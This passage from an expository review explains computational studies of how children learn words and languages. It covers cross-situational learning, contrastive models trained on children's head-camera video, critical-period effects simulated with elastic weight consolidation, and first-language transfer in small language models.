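| 2 | ball, shoe, dog | ball 2, shoe 2, cup 1, dog 1 | shoe |
| 3 | ball, cup, dog | ball 3, shoe 2, cup 2, dog 2 | gives up "shoe" and guesses again |

After the third scene, the ball has the most points. The guessing learner has to guess again, and if it remembers nothing else, it has a one in three chance of being right. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

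Fazly, Alishahi and Stevenson (2010), in *A Probabilistic Computational Model of Cross-Situational Word Learning*, refined the tally of word-object pairings. Their model divides the credit for each object among the words in the sentence, based on what it has already learned. Suppose a child hears "shoe" and "ball" while looking at both objects. The model already gives "shoe" a probability of 0.8 of meaning the shoe, and gives the new word "ball" a probability of 0.2. "Shoe" then gets 80% of the credit for the shoe and "ball" only 20%, so the model links "ball" mainly with the ball. As *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning* points out, a learner that only counts pairings would consider both objects equally likely meanings of the new word.

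A second approach is to work out what the speaker is talking about. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning*, call word learning a "chicken and egg" problem, because a child who knew either what speakers meant or what the words meant could easily work out the other. Their Bayesian model infers both together. If it has some evidence that "ball" names the ball, it can infer that "Look at the ball!" is about the ball, and that "look" need not name anything in the room. In *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, the same researchers extended the model to learn which social cues show what a speaker means. It did better than competing models on recordings of mothers and infants, though there were few recordings and the vocabulary was small.

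John Trueswell and colleagues (2013) proposed the single-guess strategy in the table, which they call "propose-but-verify". According to *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent*, they see it as more deliberate than tallying, which is supposed to work without the learner's awareness. After a wrong guess, someone who has been tallying should do better than chance on the next one, because the ball was there every time, but someone who remembers only the wrong guess should not.

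Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, describe the evidence on whether people track several possible meanings of a word at once as mixed. They also point out that early models received each scene as a short list of symbols, such as BALL and SHOE. Because someone had already picked out the objects, these models could not show whether cross-situational learning works in a real, cluttered room.

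### One child's head camera

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the symbols with video. A boy had worn a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of these recordings, about 1% of his waking hours in that period. Those 61 hours contain 37,500 transcribed utterances, or about 225,000 words.

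The model has two networks, one for pictures and one for utterances. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the program measures how similar two lists are. Training raises the similarity between a video frame and the utterance spoken at that moment, and lowers it between frames and utterances from different moments. Researchers call this contrastive learning. For frame i, the model gives the correct utterance the probability

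P = e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ)

where s_ij is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, and τ controls how much small differences count. The sum covers all the utterances in the batch. Suppose a frame of a ball has a similarity of 0.5 with "Want the ball?" and 0.3 with each of two other utterances. With τ = 0.07, the correct utterance gets a probability of about 90%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, as a language model's training does for the next word. It also does the same in the other direction, from utterances to frames.

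This is a form of cross-situational learning, because "ball" occurs more often with views of balls than with views of anything else. The model is given no assumption that words name whole objects or that two words usually have different meanings.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures and checking which picture it rated most similar to the word. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Psychologists use much the same test with infants, who look at the picture they think matches. One version of the model's test used frames from the boy's recordings and covered 22 concepts. The other used photographs of 64 kinds of object on white backgrounds.

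| Model | Frames from the boy's videos | Objects on white backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the boy's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained picture network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with text from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

Comparison with the shuffled model shows that the other models' success depends on the timing of the words. CLIP did only slightly better than the boy's model on his videos, partly because categories such as "floor" and "hand" are hard to tell apart in these frames. When objects were shown on white backgrounds, CLIP was almost perfect, while the boy's model scored above 50% for only 16 of the 64 objects. Much of what the boy's model had learned about a word was therefore tied to how things looked in his home.

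The model's mistakes also show how it learns. Adults mostly said "hand" while the boy was playing with sand, so the model linked "hand" with sand. A child who sees someone hold up a hand, or feels someone take theirs, has other evidence of what the word means.

Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can begin to connect words with objects without strong built-in assumptions about word meaning. They do not claim that children lack such assumptions, which might help them learn faster. Unlike a child, the model learns from still frames, which makes verbs hard to learn, processes the same recordings many times, and receives written words instead of sounds. It also cannot act, although it benefits from the boy's actions because the camera pointed wherever he turned his head.

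### More children and more hours

One boy's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Vong and Lake (2026) therefore used speech recognition to transcribe all 500 hours of video from the same boy, a second boy and a girl. They trained separate models on each child's data and tested them on 41 concepts in that child's videos. The best models scored 51% for the first boy, 49% for the second and 43% for the girl.

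The researchers suggest that the difference in scores comes from how often people talked about what the child could see. The girl's parents often talked to each other about other things. Using CLIP, the researchers counted 9,320 frames that closely matched the speech for the first boy, 3,514 for the second and 3,223 for the girl, the same order as the scores. But with only three children, the match could easily be a coincidence. The order also didn't hold on white backgrounds, where the girl's models did slightly better than the second boy's (30% against 28%). The first boy also had more hours of video, and some of his test frames came from videos used in training, either of which could have raised his scores.

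Training the first boy's model on about three and a half times as much video from the same home raised its score on the original 22 concepts only slightly, from 56.9% to 63.2%.

Frank and colleagues scaled up the experiment with BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera recordings. They used 2,441 hours from 48 children, which gave 1.69 million pairs of frames and utterances. They also separated learning to see from learning words by training the picture network first and then keeping it fixed. Some picture networks had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, and others only from the children's videos.

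With the largest internet-trained network, the model scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 objects on white backgrounds. Models with a network trained on children's videos scored far lower, although both kinds of network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly. The internet-trained networks also did better on frames from children's videos, so their advantage did not depend on the test photographs looking like pictures from the internet. They seem to help mainly by picking out objects in cluttered rooms. Cross-situational learning can therefore work at this scale, but the best result depends on a visual ability that nobody has yet reproduced by training a network on what children see.

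A model trained on data from one or a few children did about as well as one trained on the same amount of data from many children.

Accuracy depended much more on whether the utterances referred to something visible in the frame. A commercial AI model classified only 10% of them as doing so, and a check by human raters suggests the true share is about 16%. A model trained on just this 10% scored 88.8%, better than the model trained on everything. Removing these pairs of utterances and frames from the full collection sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of other pairs slightly improved it.

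The researchers selected the useful utterances for the model, but a child has to recognise them by working out what the speaker means. Toddlers are very sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, and those who respond more strongly to social cues tend to learn words faster. Frank and colleagues suggest building models that learn to recognise useful utterances, as the 2009 model of speakers' intentions was meant to do with lists of objects.

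### A later start and a steeper rise

To compare the models with children, Frank and colleagues assumed that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year and hears 697 utterances an hour. At that rate, their whole collection corresponds to about seven months of experience. They estimated children's scores from the vocabulary checklists in Wordbank, assuming that children who know a word pick the right picture and the others guess. If 40% of children know "shoe", the estimated score is 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%.

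Children start later than the models but then improve far more steeply. At one year, they know few of the 40 words in this comparison, although they have had more hours of experience than the models. Their scores then rise quickly during the second year, while their total experience only doubles. The models' scores rise slowly as the training set grows more than 500-fold, from 3,000 to 1.69 million pairs. Frank had found that models trained on text alone lacked the children's acceleration, and these models lacked it too, even though they also saw the objects.

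The later start is harder to interpret. The picture networks had finished learning to see before the models received any words, whereas infants learn to see and learn words at the same time. Parents may also fail to notice that an infant understands a word. These objections apply less to the steep rise, which could reflect maturation, children's growing ability to tell what others mean, or improvements that make it easier for parents to see what children already know.

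The models also tended to give similar representations to words from the same section of the checklist, such as animals or clothes. The similarities between nouns correlated with adults' judgements at up to 0.31. A simpler program that learned only from which words occur in the same utterances reached 0.45. The speech therefore contained more information about how words relate to each other than the pictures did, though the pictures added some information that the speech lacked.

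### What differs between families

BabyView also includes enough speech to train text-only language models on individual families. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) did this for 20 English-speaking families, whose transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens. They also trained models on all 2.8 million tokens together. The table shows the results for GPT-2.

| Test | Average of single-family models | All 20 families | Guessing |
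|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (Zorro) | 55.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| Properties of concepts | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |
| Word similarity (correlation with people) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

Training on more speech clearly improved the models' grammar but hardly affected their knowledge of concepts or the world. Even the small improvement in word similarity may be overstated, because a neural network represents a word differently at each layer, and the study used whichever layer best matched people's judgements on each test. In a later experiment with 4.67 million words, the correlation with those judgements was 0.13 with this method and only 0.05 when the researchers always used the last layer.

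Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. This variation interests developmental psychologists because studies of children link their progress to both the amount and the variety of the speech they hear. Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of 25 training sets to find out why some worked better than others. The best predictors included how strongly neighbouring words depend on each other and how varied the sequences of word classes are. But with so many features and so few training sets, some features will correlate with the scores by chance. Several of the best predictors, such as the number of words the child said, also partly measure the amount of text.

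To remove differences in the amount of speech, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, took 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes, drew three samples per child and trained three models on each sample. The differences between children in the models' grammar scores were small compared with the variation between samples and training runs. Much of the earlier difference between families therefore probably came from the amount of speech and chance.

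The models did differ strongly in the probabilities they gave to words. A model's surprisal averaged 0.77 bits per word lower on new speech from the home it was trained on than on speech from other homes, which corresponds to words being about 1.7 times as probable on average. The models for all 16 children showed this advantage. About 95% of it came from words missing from the model's training text, which made up only about 6% of the words tested. These can include transcription errors and the names of people, pets and unusual objects. A program that predicts each word from only the previous four showed almost the same pattern of similarity between homes, with a correlation of 0.91.

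The home a model's training speech comes from therefore clearly affects its vocabulary, and this effect was still detectable in recordings made more than a year later. There is little evidence that models learn grammar better from some homes' speech than from others', at least when trained on 100,000 words. Mixing speech from more children while keeping the total amount the same helped the models predict speech from the whole group, but had no clear effect on grammar.

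These results are for text models, and the recordings cover only a small part of what each child heard. Families could still differ in ways that matter to a child but not to a text model, such as how often they talk about what the child is looking at.

### Predicting which words a child knows

If models trained on data from a child's home capture how that child learns, they should help predict which words the child learns and when. Feng and colleagues report that the probability a model gives a word is related to when children learn it. Their more detailed analysis gives weaker support, because the models' surprisal predicted words' ages of acquisition no better than frequency did when each was combined with concreteness and word class. This was true whether the models were trained on data from single families, all the families or CHILDES.

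Feng and Frank repeated the test in two ways. In the first, the order in which models learn words did not improve predictions of children's ages of acquisition in Wordbank once they had included frequency, concreteness and word class.

In the second test, the researchers checked whether a model gave higher scores to the words a child said than to those the child did not say, for each of 20 children. If a child says "truck" but not "lamp", for example, a useful model should rank "truck" higher. Training on data from the child's own home improved the ranking by about 2.3 correct pairs in every hundred, while counting how often each word occurred in the home improved it by about 3.0. After the researchers accounted for word frequency, the model's advantage became a disadvantage of about 1.5.

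The model had therefore learned something real about each home, but word counts capture it at least as well, much as frequency did for the Spanish nouns.

### Comparing answers as well as scores

Most of these tests only count correct answers. Alvin Tan and colleagues built DevBench in 2024 to also compare a model's pattern of responses, including its mistakes, with that of children or adults who did the same tasks. It has seven tasks on words, grammar and meaning for vision-language models, which process both pictures and text.

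Suppose children hear "foot" and choose among pictures of a foot, a shoe, a cup and a tree, and 60% choose the foot and 30% the shoe. Choosing the shoe suggests that a child knows roughly what the word means. If two models both give the foot a probability of 60%, the one that gives most of the remaining probability to the shoe resembles the children more than one that gives most of it to the cup.

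Tan and colleagues found that models with better scores tended to respond more like people. They also tested checkpoints of OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, and found that its responses became more like adults' as training continued. Researchers would have to compare each checkpoint with children of a particular age to find out whether the model passes through the same stages as a child.

LEVANTE-bench, a 2026 benchmark that Frank and colleagues used, makes such comparisons possible for older children. Its vocabulary test has 159 items, each with four pictures, and comes with results from children aged 5 to 12. Children receive easier or harder items depending on how well they do, so their raw scores are not comparable. The researchers estimate each child's ability and use it to calculate the score that child would get on the whole test.

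The best model trained on BabyView scored only 48%, partly because some of the words never occur in the recordings. Children again improved more steeply than the models, but this result is less certain than the one for toddlers. The models had received the equivalent of seven months of speech, so the researchers had to extrapolate the models' learning curves by years to compare them with children of these ages.

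## Learning a second language late: the critical period

People who move to a new country as young children usually end up speaking its language much like people born there, while those who move as adults often keep an accent and still make grammatical errors decades later. A first language, however, becomes harder to lose with age. Adults who emigrate rarely forget theirs entirely, but children can. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu et al., 2024) cites a study of Korean-born adults whom French families had adopted as children. They no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

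Many researchers call these two patterns critical-period effects, whatever their cause, though the term originally implied a biological window. According to *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, the linguist Eric Lenneberg argued in the 1960s that people have to acquire language between age two and puberty. Language models do not mature, so researchers can use them to test whether learning alone produces the same effects.

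### When does the ability to learn decline?

Learning a second language takes years, so a person's final proficiency does not show when their ability to learn began to fall. Suppose it takes ten years to master English, and the ability to learn drops sharply at 15. A child who starts at 5 has the full ten years, but one who starts at 8 has only seven before the drop. Final proficiency would be lower for everyone who started after 5, even though the ability to learn does not change until 15. Short experiments don't show when the ability falls either, because adults learn faster than children in the first months.

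Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, tried to separate ability from final level with an online grammar quiz. It offered to guess people's native language and dialect, which made it popular, and the final sample had 669,498 people. The researchers modelled a person's proficiency g at age t as

g(t) = 1 − e^(−R), where R = ∫ E × r(u) du from age tₑ to age t

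Here tₑ is the age at which the person started learning English, r(u) is the learning rate at age u, and E adjusts for differences in how much English learners get. If E × r stays at 0.1 a year, a learner covers 63% of the distance to full proficiency in ten years and 86% in twenty. In the model, r is constant up to some age and then falls along an S-shaped curve. Fitting the model to the data gives that age and the steepness of the fall.

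In the best-fitting model, the learning rate began to decline at 17.4 years of age. This model explained 89% of the variation in the averaged scores, compared with 66% for a model with a constant rate. To reach the level of people who had grown up bilingual, learners had to start by the age of about 10 to 12. Those who started later had too few years before the decline, since even native speakers kept improving until about 30.

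The figure of 17.4 is disputed. In *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2021), Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that a single critical age for all learners was an artefact. When they analysed the groups separately, a model without a sudden break fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people who had moved to an English-speaking country early. The University of Groningen's *No critical period for learning grammar* (2016) also describes a gradual change in the brain's response to grammatical errors, from almost native-like in people who had started learning in their teens to very different in those who had started in their thirties.

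Small samples explain some of the disagreement. A well-known 1989 study had 69 participants. When Hartshorne and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of that size from their own data, the age at which learners first fell short of native speakers came out almost anywhere in the possible range. Studies also differ in which native speakers they compare learners with. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* reports that more late learners fall within the native range when the native speakers come from more varied backgrounds. On one grammar test, native speakers with more varied schooling scored between 73% and 100%, while a better-educated group scored between 83% and 100%.

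The shape of the decline bears on its cause. Hartshorne and colleagues argue that a plateau lasting until age 17 rules out both the hormonal changes of puberty and interference that builds up gradually as people use their first language. They leave open whether the cause is biological or social, such as leaving school, which many people do at about that age. If the decline is gradual, their argument against interference is much weaker.

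### Three explanations

On the biological account, the brain becomes less plastic (less able to reorganise itself) as it matures. One possible cause is pruning, the removal of little-used connections between neurons, which peaks in late childhood and adolescence. Some linguists propose instead that adults lose access to innate knowledge of grammar.

On a second account, entrenchment, learning itself reduces plasticity. Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph described how this could happen in a connectionist network. Each unit has an activation a between 0 and 1, and the usual training rule changes the weights leading into it in proportion to a(1 − a). Before training, most activations are near 0.5, so a(1 − a) is about 0.25. After training, many are close to 0 or 1. For an activation of 0.99, a(1 − a) is 0.0099, so the same error signal changes the weights only about 1/25 as much. A network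 that has learned its first language well would therefore be slow to adapt to another.

Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik found in *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning* that age matters more for adults whose first language is unlike the new one, which entrenchment could explain. But entrenchment can't easily explain the effects of learning a *first* language late. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* notes that researchers can study these effects only in unusual groups, because hearing children normally have a language around them from birth. In 1990, Elissa Newport reported that deaf people who had learned American Sign Language from early childhood did better on tests of its word structure than those who had started later. If the late starters had little earlier language to entrench,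 something else must have held them back.

Newport's explanation, known as "less is more", is that children benefit from remembering less. Suppose an unfamiliar word has three parts, and its meaning also has three. An adult who remembers all six must sort through nine possible pairings of a word part with a part of the meaning. A child who remembers only one of each has a single pairing to consider, and may learn the language's smallest meaningful units sooner.

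Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm this idea in 1993 with a small network that predicted the next word in an artificial language. The network failed when it was trained on complex sentences from the beginning. It succeeded when Elman started with simple sentences, or when he kept the complex ones but erased the network's memory every few words and gradually lengthened the intervals. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not replicate this in 1999. Their networks learned the complex sentences without this help, and starting with simple sentences often made them worse. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed because its initial weights were too close to zero.

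Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki revived the idea in 2025 with a language model whose memory for earlier words grew during training. It learned grammar better than models whose memory stayed the same. But all these experiments tested first-language learning, so they do not show that adults struggle with a second language because they have better memories than children.

### Two languages in one model

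Constantinescu and colleagues tested two strong claims. The first, which some proponents of entrenchment have argued, is that any successful statistical learner will show critical-period effects. A successful learner that didn't show them would refute this claim. The second is that such effects require innate constraints, which would be refuted by a general-purpose learner that showed them.

The researchers trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a masked model, on English paired with either German or Finnish. Each language had 600 million tokens of subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles, and the models normally went through each text six times. Because the tests were in English, they made English the second language to study late learning and the first language to study forgetting. The table shows the results.

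| Training | English as the second language | English as the first language |
|---|---|---|
| English only, with twice as much English text | Best | Keeps improving |
| Both languages alternating from the start | Slightly worse than one after the other | About as good as when English is the second language |
| One language, then the other | Slightly better than alternating | Almost completely lost |
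| One language, then both | GPT-2 does worse than with one after the other, RoBERTa better | Kept |
| One language, then the other with reduced plasticity | Much worse | Partly kept |

The models showed neither effect. A late start did not harm their second language, and they lost the first once they stopped receiving it. In a further experiment, the models trained on each text 48 times, which gave the first language far longer to become entrenched. They now reached nearly the same level in the second language whether they learned the two together or in sequence, but their first language still deteriorated badly when its input stopped.

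The English-only models received twice as much English, so their lead is not evidence that bilingual input does harm. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) matched the amount of English, and models that learned another language at the same time did about as well in English as models trained only on English.

### Reducing plasticity with a penalty

To produce the effects deliberately, Constantinescu and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Engineers developed this method against catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. After the model has learned the first language, the program records the value θ*ᵢ of every weight and estimates its importance Fᵢ. Training on the second language then minimises

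total loss = loss on the second language + λ × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The sum covers all the weights, and each term grows with the square of the distance between a weight's current value θᵢ and its old value. With λ = 20, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 20 × 5 × 0.01 = 1 to the loss if its importance is 5, but only 0.002 if its importance is 0.01. So the model can still change the weights that matter little for its first language.

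The importance Fᵢ estimates the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in weight i. The program samples words from the model's own predictions in the first language, calculates how fast each word's log probability changes with the weight, and averages the squares. The penalty also has a Bayesian justification, which treats what the model learned from the first language as a prior belief about the weights and updates it with data from the second.

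The constant λ controls how much plasticity remains. The researchers chose values that left the models about equally good at both languages, 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa. At these values, the models kept much of their first language but learned the second poorly, and more training on the second helped little. A higher λ fully preserved the first language but raised the average surprisal in the second by about 1.5 nats (2.2 bits).

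Both effects therefore appeared together, but the formula makes this likely because it penalises the changes that would erase the first language. Constantinescu and colleagues also did not check whether the models' grammar resembled that of people who learned English late.

They conclude that statistical learning does not inevitably produce critical-period effects. They consider their results only weak evidence that the effects in people require an innate mechanism, since another learner might show them from experience alone.

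### Speech and lost languages

Accent is one of the clearest signs that someone learned a language late, but models trained on text cannot have one. For *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), Koga, Kando and Miyao therefore trained HuBERT, a model that learns from audio, on recordings of adults talking to children in English, Japanese and French. They switched each model to its second language at one of ten points, between 5,000 and 120,000 steps into training, and always trained it on that language for 120,000 steps. In the test, the model had to recognise that a recording of "dig" was closer to another speaker's "dig" than to "dog".

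Again, neither effect appeared. Models that started English later generally distinguished its sounds as well as or better than those that started earlier. Models trained longer on English as a first language tended to lose more of it after the switch. However, even the models that switched to English earliest did worse than a model trained only on English, whereas children who start early often sound native. Koga and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may be partly responsible. They also say the results imply a need for innate mechanisms, but one kind of model and one test of sounds can't establish that.

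Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, but they looked for a different effect. International adoptees can keep traces of a language they no longer understand. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands, for instance, relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. To simulate this, the researchers trained speech-recognition models on one language, then switched them completely to another.

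A model that switched from German to French soon performed barely better on German than it would have with the wrong recordings. It eventually got 93.6% of French tokens correct, about the same as the 93.7% for a model trained only on French. But when it returned to German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 13% fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so having learned another language first does not fully explain the advantage.

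The traces were mainly in the lowest 4 of the 12 layers that process the sound. The advantage in relearning shrank the most when the researchers swapped these layers with those of a French-only model. They suggest that changing the early layers would disrupt the later ones, which depend on them. The learning rate stayed constant after an initial warm-up, so a built-in loss of plasticity cannot explain the traces.

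This is good evidence that lasting traces do not require maturation. It does not explain why adults struggle with a second language, because the model learned French as well as if French had been its first language. The results are compatible with those of Constantinescu and colleagues, because a first language can leave a trace in a model even if it is no longer usable and did not hinder the second.

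### A first look at text models' representations

Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, examined how EWC affects a text model's internal representations. They trained a two-layer GPT-2 on English and then on German or Finnish, with or without the EWC penalty. They compared the model's representations of 20 sentences per language before and after the switch using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

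After the switch, the similarity for English sentences was between 0.76 and 0.87 in the two layers, but slightly negative in the word representations that feed into them. EWC changed the similarity in the two layers by less than 0.001. It reduced changes to the weights that mattered for English by only about 6%.

The penalty was probably too weak to have much effect. The researchers used the same λ of 20 as the larger study, but the penalty's strength also depends on the importance values that λ multiplies, which vary with the model and with how the program scales them. The models were also barely trained, with 2,490 sentences per language and 70 training steps in English. Each condition was run only once, and the researchers did not test how well the models knew either language. They did not vary when the second language began, so, as they say, the study does not test for a critical period.

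### What a missing effect can tell us

A model that learns language successfully without critical-period effects can refute the claim that every successful learner must have them. Constantinescu and colleagues' GPT-2 models scored about 75% on BLiMP when they learned two languages, well below human accuracy. A defender of entrenchment could reply that the models never learned a language well enough for it to become entrenched. The longer training runs make this reply less convincing, but only a model with near-human grammar would settle the question.

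The result also depends on choices that engineers make for other reasons. Language models usually train with a learning rate that falls towards zero, which builds in a loss of plasticity. Constantinescu and colleagues followed standard practice and reset the rate to its starting value when the second language began. If they had let it keep falling, the models would probably have learned the second language less well. Capacity may also matter, because the networks that first suggested entrenchment were tiny. The researchers suspect that today's models have room to learn a second language without the same limits.

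Another difference is that most adults keep their first language while they learn the second, whereas a model that switches completely can overwrite the first language and so remove the competition between them. The closest match to an adult immigrant is a model that learns one language and is then trained on both, but GPT-2 and RoBERTa gave different results in this setup. The experiments cannot test social explanations, such as the effects of work, embarrassment about an accent or friends who speak the first language, because they do not simulate social life.

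Even the success of EWC does not favour biology over entrenchment. The researchers decide when plasticity falls, as a maturing brain might, but the model's experience of its first language determines which weights the penalty protects. A purely maturational model would reduce plasticity at a set time regardless of earlier exposure to language. It would therefore also predict difficulty for late learners of a first language, such as Newport's signers. EWC would not, because it has nothing to protect until the model has learned something.

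## How a first language affects a second

Japanese has no words for "the" and "a", so Japanese speakers learning English often say things like "I went to library". Linguists call the influence of one language on another "transfer". It is negative when it causes errors like this one, and positive when it helps, as when a Spanish speaker learning French recognises many of the words.

Some learner errors have causes other than the first language. Children who know only English say "goed", so a Japanese speaker learning English may say it for reasons unrelated to Japanese. Researchers therefore compare learners with different first languages. If Japanese speakers leave out "the" more often than German speakers with equally good English, the likely reason is that German has articles and Japanese doesn't. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train otherwise identical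 models on different first languages and then on the same English, a method they call controlled rearing.

### The Competition Model

In the 1980s, Elizabeth Bates and Brian MacWhinney proposed the Competition Model, an influential account of transfer. In this model, listeners work out who did what to whom by weighing cues such as word order, subject-verb agreement, and whether a noun refers to something alive. A cue's availability is how often it is present, its reliability is how often it points to the right answer when present, and its validity is the product of the two.

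The table gives invented figures for two cues in a language like English and in a language like Italian, which has freer word order.

| Cue to who is acting | English-like language | Italian-like language |
|---|---|---|
| The first noun is the actor | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93 | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 |
| The verb agrees with the actor | 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60 |

In "The horse kick the cows", word order suggests that the horse is kicking, but agreement suggests that the cows are. If listeners choose in proportion to each cue's validity, speakers of the English-like language pick the horse 0.93/(0.93 + 0.20) = 82% of the time, and speakers of the Italian-like language only 40%. When MacWhinney, Bates and Reinhold Kliegl gave adults sentences like this in 1984, English speakers did rely overwhelmingly on word order and Italian speakers on agreement.

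Learners start a new language with the weights from their first, so an Italian speaker new to English would often pick the cows. As the learner gains experience with English, the weights shift toward the English values. At the halfway point, the weights would be 0.67 for word order and 0.40 for agreement, and the learner would pick the horse 62% of the time. The theory predicts gradual change, and more errors where the two languages rely on different cues.

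The theory suggests that a language model should learn English better after first learning a language with similar grammar than after first learning a very different language, even though the model has no list of cues.

### One language, then English

*Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) tested how a first language affects a second in small masked models. Each model first made 100 passes over about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese. It then made another 100 passes over example sentences in that language and their English translations. The study compared each model's BLiMP score with that of a model that had skipped the first stage.

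| First language | BLiMP score | Gain from the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| French | 58.0% | 5.3 points |
| German | 61.1% | 5.2 points |
| Japanese | 56.2% | 1.5 points |
| Russian | 52.8% | 0.7 points |

French and German helped far more than Japanese and Russian, as predicted. But the scores are close to chance, and the gain for Russian is smaller than the typical variation between training runs (1.2 points). The comparison with humans is also indirect, because Oba and colleagues relied partly on a US government ranking of how hard each language is for English speakers, and assumed that English is equally hard for speakers of that language.

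Some effects were negative. Learning German first lowered the score on English irregular forms by 11.5 points. The researchers point out that other languages offer little help with irregular forms, which would explain why the score did not rise, but not why it fell so much.

Models that received each English sentence with its translation learned less English grammar than models that received it with an unrelated sentence. Oba and colleagues suggest that a model can fill in a hidden English word from the translation, without learning the grammar around it. The best method was to include the translation on every other pass.

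In *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day*, Yadavalli, Yadavalli and Tobin (2023) first trained models on child-directed speech in a first language. They then froze everything except the models' representations of individual words and trained them on conversations between English-speaking adults. The models could learn English words but had to fit them into the grammar they already had. This is an extreme version of the loss of plasticity that some accounts of late learning describe. The table shows how far each model's average BLiMP score fell below that of a model trained only on the adult conversations.

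| First language | Points behind | Millions of tokens in the first language |
|---|---|---|
| English (to children) | 5.13 | 5.0 |
| German | 6.71 | 4.8 |
| French | 7.27 | 2.5 |
| Polish | 7.57 | 0.5 |
| Japanese | 8.17 | 2.4 |
| Indonesian | 8.69 | 2.1 |

Yadavalli and colleagues conclude that languages more distant from English cause more negative transfer. However, apart from Polish, the closer languages also had more training text, so the German model may have done better than the Indonesian one because it had more than twice as much input. Their scores differ by only 2 points, and the researchers trained each model once. The comparison model could adjust all its weights to English, so a model that scored below it was not necessarily harmed by its first language.

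Tatsuya Aoyama and Nathan Schneider also froze what their models had learned from the first language in *Modeling nonnative sentence processing with L2 language models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models on web text in one language and then on English. They tested the models' grammar and checked whether the models' surprisal could help predict how long non-native speakers look at each English word.

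### Fifteen first languages

The largest of these comparisons covers 15 first languages, from German to Japanese. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models for 64,000 steps, adding English alongside the first language either from the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. For comparison, they trained English-only models with the same tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens.

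They measured positive and negative transfer separately:

positive transfer = pairs that only the bilingual model gets right / all pairs

negative transfer = pairs that only the English-only model gets right / all pairs

Suppose a bilingual model and an English-only model each get 800 of 1,000 minimal pairs right, but each gets 50 pairs right that the other gets wrong. Positive and negative transfer are then both 5%, but comparing accuracy shows only the difference between the two rates, which is zero. Both rates also include some chance disagreement, because two English-only models with different starting weights would disagree on some pairs too.

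The relationship between negative transfer and the distance between languages is more informative, because random disagreement should not depend on distance. Issam and colleagues measured distance with a database of grammatical properties, such as the usual order of verb and object. When the models learned both languages from the start, negative transfer was weakly related to distance (a rank correlation of 0.37, which could be due to chance). When the models started learning English after 48,000 steps, the correlation was 0.74.

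In this design, a model that starts English late has longer to learn its first language, but it also gets only a quarter as much English as a model that starts English from the beginning. The result therefore doesn't show that a late start alone increases transfer. Distance from English also correlates with script in this sample, since five of the six most distant languages use a non-Latin script, compared with two of the other nine.

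In a second test, each minimal pair followed a translation of the correct sentence into the first language. Psychologists use a similar method, priming, to activate a bilingual person's other language. The translations made the effect of distance between the languages much clearer. German, French and Spanish translations helped more in deeper layers of the network, while Japanese, Korean and Thai translations interfered more. When the model started learning English later, translations helped less but still interfered. People show a related pattern, since the strength of transfer depends on which language is dominant and how well they know the other.

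### Two languages from the start

Many children hear two languages from birth, and parents have long worried that this might confuse them. Zeng and colleagues tested this worry by training language models on one or two languages. They used a commercial language model to write 100 million words of conversation between parents and children in English, and then to translate the conversations into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch. The content was therefore the same across languages, which is almost never true of recordings from real families. Each bilingual model was trained on 50 million words of English and 50 million of another language. The bilingual models did about as well in English as models trained on the same amount of English alone.

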